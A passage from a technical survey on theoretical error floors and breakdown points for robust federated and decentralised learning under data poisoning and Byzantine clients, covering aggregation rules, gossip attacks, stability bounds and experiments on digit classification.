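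More data at the same poisoning rate does not remove this limit. For every learner, there is a fixed distribution on which the excess error is of order $\sqrt{d\eta}$ at infinitely many sample sizes. But a single poisoned model may not make all these errors, because the attacker mounts a separate attack on each test example. Targeted error rates can therefore exceed the worst-case accuracy loss, as can bounds from certificates that treat test examples separately.

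### The price of covering every distribution

All the floors so far describe the hardest case in a large family, and a learner may do much better on one known dataset. In Suya and colleagues' Gaussian problem with $\sigma = 0.5$, the worst possible attack lowered the accuracy of their hinge-loss learner by 2.5 points when false examples equalled a quarter of the clean data. That proportion corresponds to malicious noise at $r = 0.2$. At that rate, for threshold classifiers in general, no deterministic learner can guarantee an error below 25%, and no randomised learner can guarantee one below 12.5%.

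A quarter of the Gaussian inputs lie between 0 and 1, and most of these are labelled positive. If their correct labels were mostly negative instead, an adversary could use false examples to make the training data look much the same, and a learner that kept its threshold near 0 would misclassify most of that quarter. The general floors apply to both cases, but the figure of 2.5 points applies only to the first. An analyst with good reason to believe the data resemble the first case does not have to accept the larger general floors.

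Results for a "known distribution" remove only part of this generality, because the learner is given the frequency of each input but must still handle every labelling rule in the class.

### When honest clients disagree

The argument about $x^*$ does not apply directly when the attacker corrupts whole clients. Suppose ten clients each hold many records from the same distribution, and one is corrupted. The nine honest clients give $x^*$ its true label, so the server can follow the majority, even though a tenth of the data may be false. The ambiguity returns if the honest clients' data differ. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* that the server should ignore an unusual update from an attacker and use one from a client with rare data, but it cannot tell which of the two it has received.

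We can calculate the resulting loss exactly in a small example. Ten clients fit a single parameter $\theta$, and client $i$ has the loss $\tfrac12(\theta - c_i)^2$, where $c_i$ is the value of $\theta$ that best fits its data. Nine clients appear to have $c_i = 0$ and one appears to have $c_i = 9$. The server knows that one of the ten is corrupted.

If the outlier is corrupted, the best value for the honest clients is 0. If the outlier is honest, one of the other nine is corrupted, and the best value for the honest clients is 1. The corrupted client can imitate an honest one in every round, so the server receives the same messages in both cases. The honest clients' average loss exceeds its minimum by half the squared distance between the server's answer and the best value. An answer of 0.5 therefore gives the smallest worst-case excess loss, 0.125 in either case. A trimmed mean would discard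 the outlier and settle at 0, which gives no excess loss in the first case but 0.5 in the second.

Unlike in classification, randomising the answer does not help here, because the loss is convex. The expected loss of a random choice between several answers is at least the loss of their mean.

The honest clients disagree most if the outlier is one of them. Eight honest gradients then equal $\theta$ and one equals $\theta - 9$, so their mean is $\theta - 1$ and their average squared distance from it is

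$$G^2 = \frac{8\cdot 1^2 + 8^2}{9} = 8.$$

For one Byzantine client in ten, the floor quoted earlier was $G^2/(64\mu)$. With $\mu = 1$ this is again 0.125.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that if a share $\delta$ of the clients is Byzantine, no algorithm can guarantee an expected excess loss below a constant times $\delta G^2/\mu$, however long it trains. Their theorem assumes that $G^2$ bounds the disagreement between clients' gradients at every parameter setting, but Allouah and colleagues point out that even ordinary least-squares regression can violate this assumption. For example, if one client has the loss $\tfrac12\theta^2$ and another has a loss that does not depend on $\theta$, their gradients are $\theta$ and 0. The average squared distance from the mean gradient is then $\theta^2/4$, which grows without limit as $\theta$ moves away from 0.

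Allouah and colleagues therefore use a weaker condition, $(G,B)$-gradient dissimilarity. With $H$ for the set of honest clients, $L_i$ for the loss of client $i$ and $L_H$ for the average honest loss, it requires

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H} \big\|\nabla L_i(\theta) - \nabla L_H(\theta)\big\|^2 \;\le\; G^2 + B^2\,\big\|\nabla L_H(\theta)\big\|^2$$

for every $\theta$. Honest clients may now disagree more when the model is far from their joint optimum, where the average gradient is large. At the optimum the last term is zero, and only $G^2$ remains. The two clients in the regression example satisfy the condition with $G = 0$ and $B = 1$.

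### A breakdown point below one half

Allowing this extra disagreement lets the attacker cause more error. In the example with ten clients, every loss had the same curvature, so each client had the same influence on the optimum. Allouah and colleagues divide the $n$ clients into three groups with different curvatures. The first $f$ clients' losses are minimised at a distant point $z$, and the last $f$ clients' losses at 0. The remaining $n-2f$ clients' losses are also minimised at 0 but are flatter. Either the first group or the last is corrupted, and the server cannot tell which.

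In the extreme case, the middle group's losses are flat, so its clients don't affect the optimum. That leaves $f$ honest clients and $f$ corrupted ones, and the honest optimum is either $z$ or 0, depending on which group is honest. The distance between $z$ and 0 can be arbitrarily large, so no algorithm can guarantee any finite error.

It remains to check when this arrangement satisfies the dissimilarity condition. Among the $n-f$ honest clients, $f$ have some gradient $g$ and the others have gradient zero. The average squared distance from the mean gradient is then $(n-2f)/f$ times the squared length of the mean. The condition therefore holds, even with $G=0$, if $B^2 \ge (n-2f)/f$, or equivalently if

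$$\frac{f}{n} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2+B^2}.$$

The right-hand side is the breakdown point. It is one half when $B = 0$, a third when $B^2 = 1$ and a tenth when $B^2 = 8$. (On a communication graph, the breakdown point also depends on who is connected to whom.)

Below the breakdown point the middle group cannot be completely flat, and this limits how far away $z$ can be. By choosing the curvatures and $z$ to do as much harm as the condition allows, Allouah and colleagues obtain the floor

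$$\frac{f\,G^2}{8\mu\,\big(n-(2+B^2)f\big)}.$$

The 8 comes from the same geometry as before. The best answer is halfway between the two optima. Halving a distance divides its square by 4, and the factor of one half in the loss raises the divisor to 8.

For ten clients, the floor in units of $G^2/\mu$ is:

| Corrupted clients | $B^2 = 0$ | $B^2 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 0.042 | 0.063 |
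| 3 | 0.094 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.250 | no finite guarantee |

With $B^2 = 1$, going from two to three corrupted clients raises the floor sixfold, because the numerator grows from 2 to 3 while the factor $n - (2+B^2)f$ shrinks from 4 to 1. With $B = 0$, the same step raises the floor by a factor of 2.25. Near the breakdown point, miscounting the corrupted clients by one can therefore matter far more than the theorem's constants.

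Training runs can also fail well before half the clients are corrupted. In an experiment by Allouah and colleagues, ten honest clients, each holding images of only one handwritten digit, trained a logistic regression model while Byzantine clients flipped the signs of their gradients. All four robust aggregation rules tested failed once more than a quarter of the clients were Byzantine. This is consistent with a breakdown point below one half but does not prove it, because another algorithm might have succeeded. A breakdown point of exactly a quarter would require $B^2 = 2$.

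Finding the right $B$ for a real system is hard, because the condition has to hold at every parameter setting. Allouah and colleagues estimated $G$ and $B$ on the digits by checking 101 points on a line between a trained model and a very distant one. Any bound computed from these estimates could be wrong, since the honest clients may disagree more somewhere off the line. The pair $(G, B)$ is also not unique, since a larger $B$ often allows a smaller $G$.

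For convex losses, $B^2 = 2L_{\max}/\mu - 1$ is a proven choice, where $L_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of any honest client's loss. If $L_{\max}/\mu$ is 10, then $B^2 = 19$ and the breakdown point is below 5%. The clients' training could still succeed at 5% corruption, because a smaller $B$ may describe the same clients, and the hardest problem with $B^2 = 19$ may be very different from theirs.

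### Algorithms that come close to the floor

To match their floor, Allouah and colleagues analyse gradient descent with an aggregation rule whose output has a squared distance from the honest mean of at most $\kappa$ times the average squared distance of the honest gradients from that mean. After enough rounds, the excess loss is at most

$$\frac{\kappa\,G^2}{2\mu\,(1-\kappa B^2)},$$

provided that $\kappa B^2 < 1$. No rule can have a $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$. Substituting this value gives the same breakdown point and, as already noted, four times the floor.

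Nearest-neighbour mixing attains the best $\kappa$ up to a constant factor. It replaces each gradient with the average of the gradients closest to it before a robust rule combines them. The constant factor can greatly weaken the guarantee. Take ten clients, two of them corrupted, with $B^2 = 1$. In units of $G^2/\mu$, the error floor is 0.063, and a rule with the best $\kappa$ guarantees an error of at most 0.25. A rule with twice the best $\kappa$ guarantees only 1.0, which is 16 times the floor. With three corrupted clients, that rule has $\kappa B^2 = 1.5$ and no guarantee. The error bound is therefore tight up to a constant when the fraction of corrupted clients is well below the breakdown point, but no known rule provably tolerates every fraction up to that point.

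Karimireddy and colleagues match their own lower bound by averaging the clients' updates in small random groups, called buckets, before aggregating them. This makes the aggregator's inputs more alike, although a corrupted client corrupts the average of its whole bucket. For general smooth losses, the squared norm of the gradient after long training with exact gradients is then of order $\delta G^2$, which equals their lower bound up to a constant factor.

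They also describe a way to avoid the floor. A sufficiently large model may fit every honest client's data at once, so that all honest gradients vanish at a shared optimum and $G = 0$. In the earlier example, one value of $\theta$ would then suit both the client at 9 and those at 0. As training approaches such an optimum, honest gradients become nearly identical and false ones stand out. Both papers prove convergence to the best honest loss in this case, provided $B$ is small enough. But zero excess training loss does not ensure good predictions on new data. A large model can usually fit the same training data in many ways, and corrupted clients may still influence which of these fits training finds.

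*Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) bounds both the lowest achievable final error and the computation needed to approach it, for methods that see only noisy gradients from random batches of data. The paper measures error by the length of the average honest gradient and splits it into a part that more training removes and a part that always remains. With a uniform limit $G^2$ on disagreement, the part that remains is at least of order $\sqrt{\kappa}\,G$.

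The result from Shi and colleagues covers "all algorithms" in a narrower sense than the others. Karimireddy and colleagues let the designer pick the best aggregation rule, while Shi and colleagues consider the worst rule with a given $\kappa$. Their bound is the right limit for someone who knows only $\kappa$, but a particular rule with that coefficient may do better.

The floor on computation shows that corruption removes much of the benefit of having many clients. For strongly convex losses, the number of gradient queries per client needed to bring the removable error down to $\varepsilon$ is at least of order

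$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\kappa + \frac{1}{n-f}\right),$$

plus a term that does not depend on noise, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of each client's gradient. If a tenth of the clients are corrupted, the best possible $\kappa$ is 0.125. Going from ten clients to 1,000 then reduces the bracket from 0.24 to 0.13, whereas without corruption the same growth would cut it a hundredfold.

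Shi and colleagues also construct methods that match their lower bounds up to logarithmic factors for non-convex losses. They describe their bounds for strongly convex losses as tight too, but their summary table shows a gap between the upper and lower bounds that depends on the condition number. If that number is 100, the upper bound on the permanent error is ten times the lower bound, ignoring constant factors.

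### Excess loss and observed damage

All these federated lower bounds concern how well the model fits the honest clients' training data. The proofs use simple curves with no labels or test set as their hard problems, so bounding accuracy requires a further argument. If $\theta$ in the ten-client example were a classification threshold, the same excess loss of 0.125 could leave accuracy unchanged or reduce it to zero, depending on what share of the test inputs lie between 0 and 0.5.

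An experiment by Karimireddy and colleagues shows how much the actual damage can depend on the algorithm rather than the floor. Five of 25 clients copied one honest client's updates. As in the two-world argument, the server could not recognise the copies as false. The table gives test accuracy on handwritten digits under this attack, first with similar data on every client and then with the images sorted by digit before they were divided among the clients.

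| Aggregation rule | Similar clients | Different clients | Different clients, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 93.2% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 90.4% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Median | 90.8% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 92.9% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 93.2% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all updates, and centred clipping limits how far each update can pull the result from a reference point. All the rules were tested against the same type of attack on the same task, so no floor for the task can explain the difference between 37% and 93%. Krum did badly because it uses one client's update at a time, and no single client's data covered all the digits. The mean did best only because the attackers copied honest updates instead of sending extreme values.

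Observed damage can also be much smaller than the floor. The floor is guaranteed to hold in at least one of two situations, but a real system may be in the other. If the unusual client really is corrupted, a trimmed mean that discards it loses nothing. $G$ also has to bound the disagreement between honest clients at parameter settings that training may never reach, and they may disagree far less at the settings it does reach. On the digits, Allouah and colleagues found that an error bound based on a uniform $G$ was extremely large compared with one that used both $G$ and $B$ for the same clients.

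## Why corrupted data and arbitrary messages have different limits

A corrupted client can create the ambiguity in the two-world argument about ten clients by following the protocol on false data, without forging any messages. In 2024, Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that data poisoning can force an excess loss of order $\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{G^2}{\mu}$ on any standard gradient-based algorithm. They also proved that training with momentum and a trimmed mean keeps the excess loss to the same order under Byzantine attacks, provided the corrupted share is below one half by a fixed margin. By this measure, an attacker who can send arbitrary messages can do at most a constant factor more damage than one who can only corrupt data.

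Experiments suggested a larger difference. Boudou and colleagues list five papers in which Byzantine attacks, such as sign flipping, lowered test accuracy more than poisoning attacks, such as label flipping. But the poisoning attacks may have been weak, so we have to compare the worst cases on unseen data to find out whether Byzantine attackers have more power.

### What the equivalence results assume

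Under the 2024 result, the limits for corrupted data and arbitrary messages could still differ in two ways, one of which is the constant factor. With one corrupted client out of ten, the explicit guarantee from Farhadkhani and colleagues is an excess loss of at most $3.8\,G^2/\mu$ after long training. This is about 240 times the floor of $G^2/(64\mu)$, compared with four times for the ideal aggregation rule.

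The other is the supply of data. In the 2024 analysis, honest clients draw a fresh example in every round, so the loss it bounds is already the loss on new data. Real clients usually reuse a fixed dataset, and a model can fit those examples better than new ones. Farhadkhani and colleagues also treat fixed datasets, in which $b$ of every client's $m$ records may be false in addition to the $f$ wholly corrupted clients. The lowest achievable excess loss is then of order

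$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{G^2}{\mu} + \frac{b}{m}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the gradients within a client's own data. Again it makes no difference to the order whether the $f$ clients send false gradients or arbitrary vectors. But this result concerns the loss on the honest training records, not on new data.

In an earlier paper, *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) claim a more literal equivalence for personalised federated learning, in which every client keeps its own model and a penalty pulls it towards a shared one. Suppose a Byzantine client steers the shared model to some target by sending messages that converge to a fixed vector. An honest client with a suitable local model would send that same vector. The attacker can therefore label enough examples with this local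 model, train on them as the protocol requires, and bring the shared model as close to the target as it likes.

The proof requires convex losses, a single attacker and local training that recovers any model from enough data. It also assumes that the server adds up the messages without a robust aggregation rule. Boudou and colleagues object that the result is therefore irrelevant to robust training, since plain averaging already offers no guarantee. The proof also requires that the false dataset be allowed to depend on the honest clients' data.

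### How much one honest example can matter

Boudou and colleagues compare the two threats through uniform stability, a measure of how strongly a training algorithm reacts to a single example. Let $S$ and $S'$ be two versions of the honest clients' data that differ in one example, and let $\mathcal{A}(S)$ be the model that training on $S$ produces. The algorithm is $\varepsilon$-uniformly stable if, for every such pair and every possible test example $z$,

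$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\mathcal{A}(S); z) - \ell(\mathcal{A}(S'); z)\big] \le \varepsilon,$$

where the average is over the algorithm's random choices.

The generalisation error is the expected difference between the loss on new data and the loss on the honest training data. A training example differs from a new one only in that the model has trained on it. If we replace it with another draw from the same client's distribution and retrain, the original example is new to the resulting model. This replacement changes the loss by at most $\varepsilon$, so the generalisation error is also at most $\varepsilon$.

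Corrupted clients can make training much less stable. Let the loss be smooth and convex with slope at most $C$, and let each client hold $m$ examples. After $T$ rounds with step size $\gamma$, stability under data poisoning is at most

$$\frac{2\gamma C^2 T}{n-f}\left(f + \frac{1}{m}\right),$$

and Boudou and colleagues prove a matching floor up to a constant factor. In the bracket, $1/m$ is the usual effect of one changed example, and $f$ is the attacker's contribution, which does not shrink when clients collect more data. With five corrupted clients and 100 examples per client, $f$ is 500 times as large as $1/m$.

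The attacker's contribution, divided by $n-f$, is $f/(n-f)$. When at least a third of the clients mount Byzantine attacks, it becomes at least of order $\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$. If the corrupted share stays a fixed distance below one half, this lower bound has the same order as $\sqrt{f/(n-f)}$, and there is a matching upper bound. As the share approaches one half, the lower bound grows without limit.

Both lower bounds apply to SMEA (smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging), an aggregation rule that averages the group of $n-f$ messages with the least spread. The upper bound for poisoning holds for every rule that averages $n-f$ gradients, however it picks them. Nobody has shown the same separation for very different rules such as the trimmed mean.

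### One changed example, two attackers

The proofs use a problem with a single parameter $\theta$ and the loss $z\theta$, where each example $z$ is a number between $-C$ and $C$. The gradient is $z$, so a client that follows the protocol reports the average of its examples. In a small case, $C = 1$ and 15 clients have one example each. Five of the clients are corrupted, so SMEA has to keep ten of the 15 reports.

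For data poisoning, suppose five clients report −1, five report 0.83 and five report 0. The corrupted clients may be either those reporting −1 or those reporting 0.83. The aggregate is the average of the ten reports with the smallest variance, which are the zeros and the 0.83s, so it is 0.41. If one honest client's example changes from 0 to −1, the ten reports with the smallest variance become the six reports of −1 and the four remaining zeros, and their average is −0.6. This one example moves the aggregate by 1.01, whereas it would have moved the mean of ten reports by 0.1 without corrupted clients.

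No choice of false data can do much better. A changed example can make the rule swap at most five of its ten selected clients, and each swap changes the sum by at most 2, so the swaps change the average by at most 1.0. The example itself adds at most 0.2. Clients that the rule selects in both runs do not increase the distance between the two models, because even a false dataset produces gradients of a convex loss.

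A Byzantine attacker can exceed this ceiling of 1.2. Suppose five honest clients report 1 and five report −1, the widest possible spread, and the five corrupted clients all send 2. The rule selects the five 2s and the five 1s because their variance is 0.25, while that of the ten honest reports is 1. The aggregate is 1.5, larger than any honest gradient could be. But if one particular honest client reports 0 instead of 1, the corrupted clients send an enormous number. The rule then discards their messages and averages the honest reports, which gives −0.1, a change of 1.6 in the aggregate.

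The attacker here can do two things that a poisoner cannot, which are to send values that no data could produce and to react to what an honest client has just sent. Reacting alone would be enough in this example. If the corrupted clients send 1 in the original case and −1 in the changed one, the aggregate moves from 1 to −1, a change of 2.

Oversized messages matter most as the corrupted share approaches one half. When seven of 15 clients are corrupted, the attack in the proof produces an aggregate of 2.3, although honest gradients never exceed 1. A server that knows $C$ could clip every message to length $C$ without altering honest ones. The aggregate could then change by at most $2C$ in any round, so the Byzantine term would be bounded.

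The advantage from reacting depends on what the poisoner knows. In the analysis by Boudou and colleagues, the poisoner cannot see the examples that honest clients drew, so it must use the same false data against both versions of the honest data. A poisoner that could see those examples first could also choose between 1 and −1, and the aggregate would again change by 2. In the exact programs of Sosnin and colleagues, the poisoner has this knowledge, so the separation does not carry over to their setting.

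Boudou and colleagues suggest removing both Byzantine powers with zero-knowledge proofs, which show cryptographically that a computation is correct without revealing its inputs. Each client would commit to a dataset before training and prove that its messages follow from it. This reduces a Byzantine attack to data poisoning, but it does not prevent clients from using false data.

### A factor of two or three

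Dividing the Byzantine floor by the poisoning rate gives the size of the separation, up to a constant:

$$\frac{n-f}{\sqrt{f(n-2f)}}.$$

For 15 clients, the values are:

| Corrupted clients | Poisoning, $f/(n-f)$ | Byzantine, $\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 1.41 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 2.65 | 3.0 |

The paper describes the Byzantine rate as strictly worse, which is true only in a limited sense. At a fixed corrupted share, the ratio does not depend on the number of clients. With 40% of clients corrupted, for example, it is 2.1 for both 15 and 15,000 clients. It grows only when the honest majority is very narrow, a condition under which few systems would attempt to train. It reaches 7.2 when 50 of 101 clients are corrupted and 22 when 500 of 1,001 are.

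The proof of the separation also covers only convex losses. For strongly convex losses, Boudou and colleagues prove upper bounds for both threats but no lower bound for Byzantine attacks. The attacker's contribution to those upper bounds no longer grows with the number of rounds. For non-convex losses, which include neural networks, they prove only upper bounds, and different upper bounds do not prove that the worst cases differ.

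### From sensitivity to error on new data

Stability gives an upper bound on generalisation error, but it depends only on the most sensitive pair of datasets, which clients might almost never draw. Even a lower bound on stability therefore does not prove harm on new data. To show that Byzantine attacks increase generalisation error, Boudou and colleagues needed a data distribution on which the instability always has an effect.

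They give each client a single example and have all but one of the honest clients always draw the same value. The remaining honest client draws 0 or $-C$ with equal probability, so there are only two possible honest datasets, which differ in one example. Training produces the model $\theta_0$ if this client draws 0 and $\theta_C$ if it draws $-C$.

When the draw is 0, the client's training loss is 0 and its expected loss on new data is $-\tfrac12 C\theta_0$. When the draw is $-C$, the training loss is $-C\theta_C$ and the expected loss on new data is $-\tfrac12 C\theta_C$. Averaging the two differences gives $\tfrac14 C(\theta_C - \theta_0)$. The other honest clients contribute nothing, because their new data are identical to their training data. The size of the generalisation error is therefore

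$$\frac{C\,|\theta_C - \theta_0|}{4(n-f)}.$$

The numerator is exactly how much the changed example can alter the loss. On this distribution, generalisation error is proportional to stability whether attackers corrupt data or send arbitrary messages, so the gap in stability between the two threats produces a gap in generalisation error.

The factor $1/(4(n-f))$ applies to both threats, so it cancels in their ratio, but it makes the error small when there are many clients. With $\gamma = C = 1$ and five rounds, the poisoning ceiling on this distribution is 0.15 when 5 of 15 clients are corrupted and about 0.001 when 500 of 1,500 are. More of the instability might become error under other distributions, but the proof does not include an example.

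Boudou and colleagues ran this problem with 15 clients, five rounds and between one and seven corrupted clients. Under poisoning, the measured error was close to the upper bound. With five corrupted clients, for example, the error was 0.127 and the bound was 0.15. The Byzantine clients watched the one honest client whose data could vary, then sent the most extreme values that the rule would still select. They caused a clearly larger error than poisoning did at every level of corruption, including the levels below one third. Because the poisoning attack was nearly the strongest possible, a weak attack does not explain this difference, as it might have in the earlier experiments.

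### Fewer than a third corrupted

Attack experiments, such as those by Mouri and colleagues and by Karimireddy and colleagues, often corrupt about a fifth of the clients. The separation theorem does not apply at that fraction. When fewer than a third of the clients are corrupted, the best known Byzantine floor is of order $f/(n-2f)$, which is at most twice the poisoning rate of $f/(n-f)$, and the Byzantine ceiling is of order $\sqrt{f/(n-f)}$. The true Byzantine rate could lie anywhere between the two. With one corrupted client among 100, the poisoning rate and the Byzantine floor are both about 0.01 and the ceiling is about 0.1, ignoring constants.

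The attack with oversized messages is much weaker in this range. With three corrupted clients among 15, the 12 honest clients split into six on each side, and SMEA selects 12 reports. Any selection that includes the three corrupted clients also needs nine honest ones, so at least three must come from the opposite side. This mixture already has a large variance, so SMEA will drop the corrupted clients unless they moderate their messages.

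Boudou and colleagues conjecture that the lower bound of $f/(n-2f)$ is tight for gradient descent with SMEA. If they are right, the limits for corrupted data and arbitrary messages differ by only a constant factor when $f/n$ is below one third, and their rates differ only as $f/n$ approaches one half. The numerical experiment covers seven settings with 15 clients, which is not enough to distinguish a constant factor from a different rate.

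Byzantine attackers have more power over generalisation error in some convex problems with heavy corruption, but it is unknown whether this caused the differences in the earlier experiments. Those differences could also have come from the constant-factor gap in training loss that the equivalence results allow, or from weak poisoning attacks.

### Generalisation error is one part of the damage

The excess loss on new data is at most the generalisation error plus the excess training loss, and an attacker can increase either. Boudou and colleagues point out that, under data poisoning, plain averaging is as stable as training without any corrupted clients, because the false datasets are the same in both runs being compared and so add no sensitivity to the honest examples. The mean can therefore have a low generalisation error and still be a poor defence, since extreme false data can make its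 loss very high on training data and new data alike.

For strongly convex losses, Boudou and colleagues add the two parts together. Under data poisoning with SMEA, the expected excess loss on new data is at most of order

$$\frac{C^2}{\mu}\left(\frac{f}{n-2f} + \frac{1}{(n-2f)m}\right).$$

This bound covers the whole excess test loss, but it omits the constant and still has to be converted into accuracy. That conversion is impossible for the linear problem used to show the separation, because the problem has no labels to predict and, unless the honest examples average to zero, its loss has no minimum from which to measure an excess.

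## How the communication graph changes the limit

Without a server, no party sees every message, so a Byzantine node can send different models to different neighbours. The accuracy loss can depend on which honest node's model we test, and the worst case depends on both the number of corrupted nodes and their positions in the graph.

### Stubborn nodes

In a decentralised version of the threshold example, a connected graph replaces the server. The eight honest nodes start at 0, the two corrupted nodes start at 2, and $s = 0.5$. In every round, each node updates its threshold to a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' thresholds. This repeated local averaging is called gossip.

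Suppose first that the corrupted nodes only poison their data, which makes them start at 2, and then follow the protocol. Suppose also that the protocol is balanced, meaning that each node's threshold has a total weight of 1 across all the averages in a round. The average of the ten thresholds then stays at 0.4, and every node converges to that value. Accuracy falls from 97.7% to 94.1%, as it did with a server.

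Both Byzantine nodes can ignore what they receive and send 2 in every round. The honest nodes then converge to 2, and accuracy falls to 51.1%. One such node would have the same effect, but more slowly. No attack can do more damage, because averages of numbers between −2 and 2 stay in that range, and accuracy is lowest at its two ends. The worst-case accuracy loss is therefore 46.6 points on any connected graph, compared with 3.6 points for data poisoning.

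Stubborn nodes can also pull in opposite directions. If the ten nodes form a line with one corrupted node at each end, one can always send −2 and the other 2. Each honest node's threshold then settles halfway between those of its two neighbours, so the honest thresholds are evenly spaced from −1.56 to 1.56. Their average is 0, and a model with that threshold still scores 97.7%, so testing only the averaged model would show no damage. But no honest node holds that model. The honest nodes' own models average 77.8% accuracy, and the two worst score 56.7%.

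### How many corrupted neighbours a node can tolerate

Robust aggregation rules limit the influence of stubborn nodes, but Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024) prove in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* that no rule can do so beyond a certain level of corruption. They require only that the honest nodes, which start with different vectors, end up closer to the honest average in mean squared distance after exchanging messages.

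The limit depends on two properties of the graph. One is $b$, the largest number of Byzantine neighbours that any honest node has (or the total weight of those links, if links are weighted). The other is the algebraic connectivity $\lambda_2$ of the graph that remains when the Byzantine nodes are removed. $\lambda_2$ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of that graph's Laplacian, a matrix with each node's number of neighbours on the diagonal and −1 for every link. It is zero if the honest nodes form separate groups with no links between them, and small if cutting a few links would separate them. It equals $h$ for $h$ fully connected honest nodes, but 0.12 for nine honest nodes in a line.

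No algorithm can achieve the goal on every honest graph if the only guarantee is that the graph's connectivity $\lambda_2$ is at least some value, and that value is $2b$ or less. For example, in a network of three nodes that are all connected to each other, A holds 0, B holds 2, and C is Byzantine. Here $b = 1$ and the honest graph has $\lambda_2 = 2$, which is exactly $2b$. C tells A that it holds −2 and tells B that it holds 4. A cannot tell which neighbour is honest. If B is, the honest average is 1, and if C is, the average is −1. Moving towards either value takes A farther from the other, so A can do no better than stay at 0. B faces the same choice between 1 and 3.

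The general proof replaces each of the three nodes with a group. The honest nodes can then have any number of honest neighbours, but the confusion remains because it depends on how few links join the honest groups.

In a fully connected network, $\lambda_2 > 2b$ requires more than two honest nodes for every Byzantine one, so fewer than a third of the nodes may be Byzantine. With a server and similar data on every client, the breakdown point was one half. C's attack would not work there because each client sends the server a single message, so it cannot send conflicting ones.

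CS₊, the best practical rule that Gaucher and colleagues propose, comes within a factor of two of the limit. Each node computes the differences between its neighbours' models and its own, shortens the longest ones to the length of the $2b$-th longest, and moves its model by a fraction of their sum. An older rule, nearest-neighbour averaging, discards the $b$ longest differences instead. The table applies the guarantees to two fully connected groups of 13 honest nodes. Each node is also linked to eight nodes in the other group, which gives $\lambda_2 = 16$.

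| Rule | Condition for the guarantee | Byzantine neighbours tolerated at $\lambda_2 = 16$ |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for any rule | $\lambda_2 > 2b$ | 7 |
| Clipping by a node that knows who is honest | $\lambda_2 > 2b$ | 7 |
| CS₊ | $\lambda_2 > 4b$ | 3 |
| Nearest-neighbour averaging | $\lambda_2 > 8b$ | 1 |

The clipping rule in the second row shows that the limit is exact in principle, but the rule needs information that no real node has. Whether a practical rule can do as well is an open question. In a fully connected network, CS₊ has a guarantee when fewer than a fifth of the nodes are Byzantine.

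The guarantee also covers only one exchange, and repeated exchanges can leave the honest nodes further from their original average. With 20 honest nodes and two Byzantine ones, all connected to each other, one exchange under CS₊ reduces the honest nodes' mean squared distance from that average to at most 40% of its starting value. Many exchanges bring the honest nodes into agreement, but the proof allows the point they agree on to have a squared distance from the original average of about three times the starting mean squared distance.

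These conditions describe classes of graphs, so a particular network with $\lambda_2 \le 2b$ may still be safe, but proving it would require some other property. For example, the condition on $\lambda_2$ does not guarantee safety for the nine honest nodes in a line against even one Byzantine neighbour.

### An attack on the weakest connection

Gaucher and colleagues also designed an attack for sparse graphs, called Spectral Heterogeneity. An earlier attack, Dissensus, pushes each honest node away from its neighbours to maximise disagreement after the next exchange. Like other attacks planned only one round ahead, it can have little lasting effect, because further averaging may quickly remove the disagreement. Spectral Heterogeneity pushes apart the two parts of the graph that are most weakly connected to each other, which creates the kind of disagreement that averaging removes most slowly.

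In *Achieving Optimal Breakdown for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, the first version of the same paper, Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024) tested four attacks on the graph from the table, with six Byzantine neighbours per honest node. The nodes trained a small neural network on handwritten digits. All the robust rules eventually withstood the two attacks that don't use the graph's structure, but a method based on nearest-neighbour averaging failed to learn under the Spectral Heterogeneity attack. An early version of the clipping rule and an older method, ClippedGossip, both remained accurate.

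This failure doesn't contradict any theorem, because nearest-neighbour averaging has a guarantee for only one Byzantine neighbour, and here there were six. But the attacks that ignore the graph had given a much lower attack bound for nearest-neighbour averaging. In the final version of the paper, with more heterogeneous data, Spectral Heterogeneity also disrupted ClippedGossip more than Dissensus or "A Little Is Enough" did, while CS₊ held up well. Those results are for training loss, so they give no attack bound on accuracy.

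### Poisoned labels and the plain average

A node that poisons only its labels follows the protocol and so cannot be stubborn. For this weaker threat, Peng and colleagues prove that the plain weighted mean has an error limit that does not depend on the graph.

Let $\delta$ be the share of poisoned nodes in the whole network, and let $\zeta$ be the greatest distance between a poisoned node's gradient and the honest nodes' average gradient. Balanced averaging leaves the mean of all the models unchanged, so the mean moves only with the average gradient of all nodes, including the poisoned ones. This average differs from the honest average by at most $\delta\zeta$. Training stops when the average over all nodes reaches zero, and at that point the norm of the honest average gradient is at most $\delta\zeta$. The graph affects how far individual nodes stray from the mean model, but this effect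 disappears with long training and small steps.

The threshold example meets the limit exactly. If each honest node has the loss $\tfrac12 t^2$ and each poisoned node has the loss $\tfrac12(t-2)^2$, the two gradients differ by 2 everywhere, so the limit is $0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$. Training ends at $t = 0.4$, where the honest gradient is also 0.4.

This result requires balanced weights. Suppose the ten nodes form a star, with nine connected only to a central hub, and every node gives equal weight to itself and each of its neighbours. The hub's starting value has five times as much influence on the final threshold as any other node's. With no further training, two poisoned nodes that start at 2 move the threshold to 0.29 if neither is the hub, but to 0.86 if one is. Accuracy is 95.9% in the first case and 80.6% in the second. With balanced weights, it is 94.1% in both.

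For robust rules, what matters is the local share $\delta_{\max}$, the largest share of poisoned nodes in any group made up of an honest node and its neighbours. Let $\xi$ be the greatest distance between an honest node's gradient and the honest average. When the honest data differ so much that $\xi$ and $\zeta$ are of the same order, Peng and colleagues obtain these limits on the squared length of the honest gradient:

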